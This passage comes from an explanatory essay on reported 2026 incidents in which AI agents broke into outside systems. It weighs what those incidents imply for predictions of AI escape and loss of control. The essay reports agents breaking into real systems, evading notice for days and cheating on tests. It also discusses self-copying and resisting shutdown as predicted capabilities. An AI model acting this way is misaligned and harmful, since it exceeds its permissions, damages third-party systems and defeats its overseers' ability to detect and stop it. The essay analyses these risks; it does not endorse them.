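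Toner is right that nobody knows how to remove the underlying misalignment, but a company can prevent a break-in without removing it. Preventing the July attack, however, would not have prevented the first break-in, because Anthropic's models had already broken into outside systems through a contractor's mistake. Different models got out by different routes within seven months. This supports the claim that some break-in was very likely by the middle of 2026, given how companies were then testing their models, but it does not show that one was inevitable.

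Uncharted Territories' *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* argues that since the pessimists correctly predicted an escape, their other predictions are now more likely, including that AI systems will copy themselves across the internet and try to neutralise humans. The break-in does make those predictions more likely, but how much depends on how surprising it was to people who reject the pessimists' theory. Suppose someone gave the theory a 10% chance, and thought a break-in by July was 90% likely if the theory was true and 45% likely if it was false. After the break-in, they should raise the theory's probability to 18%. Alexander considers the break-in a natural result of two known facts, that AI models cheat on tests and that they have become excellent hackers. If so, people who reject the theory should also have expected the break-in, and the probability should rise by less.

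For lasting loss of control, the evidence is weaker still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged existing systems incapable of causing it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. The July agents made some of this look closer, since they reached real systems and evaded notice for days. But Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to avoid human control. OpenAI's agents were still running on computers that OpenAI could switch off.
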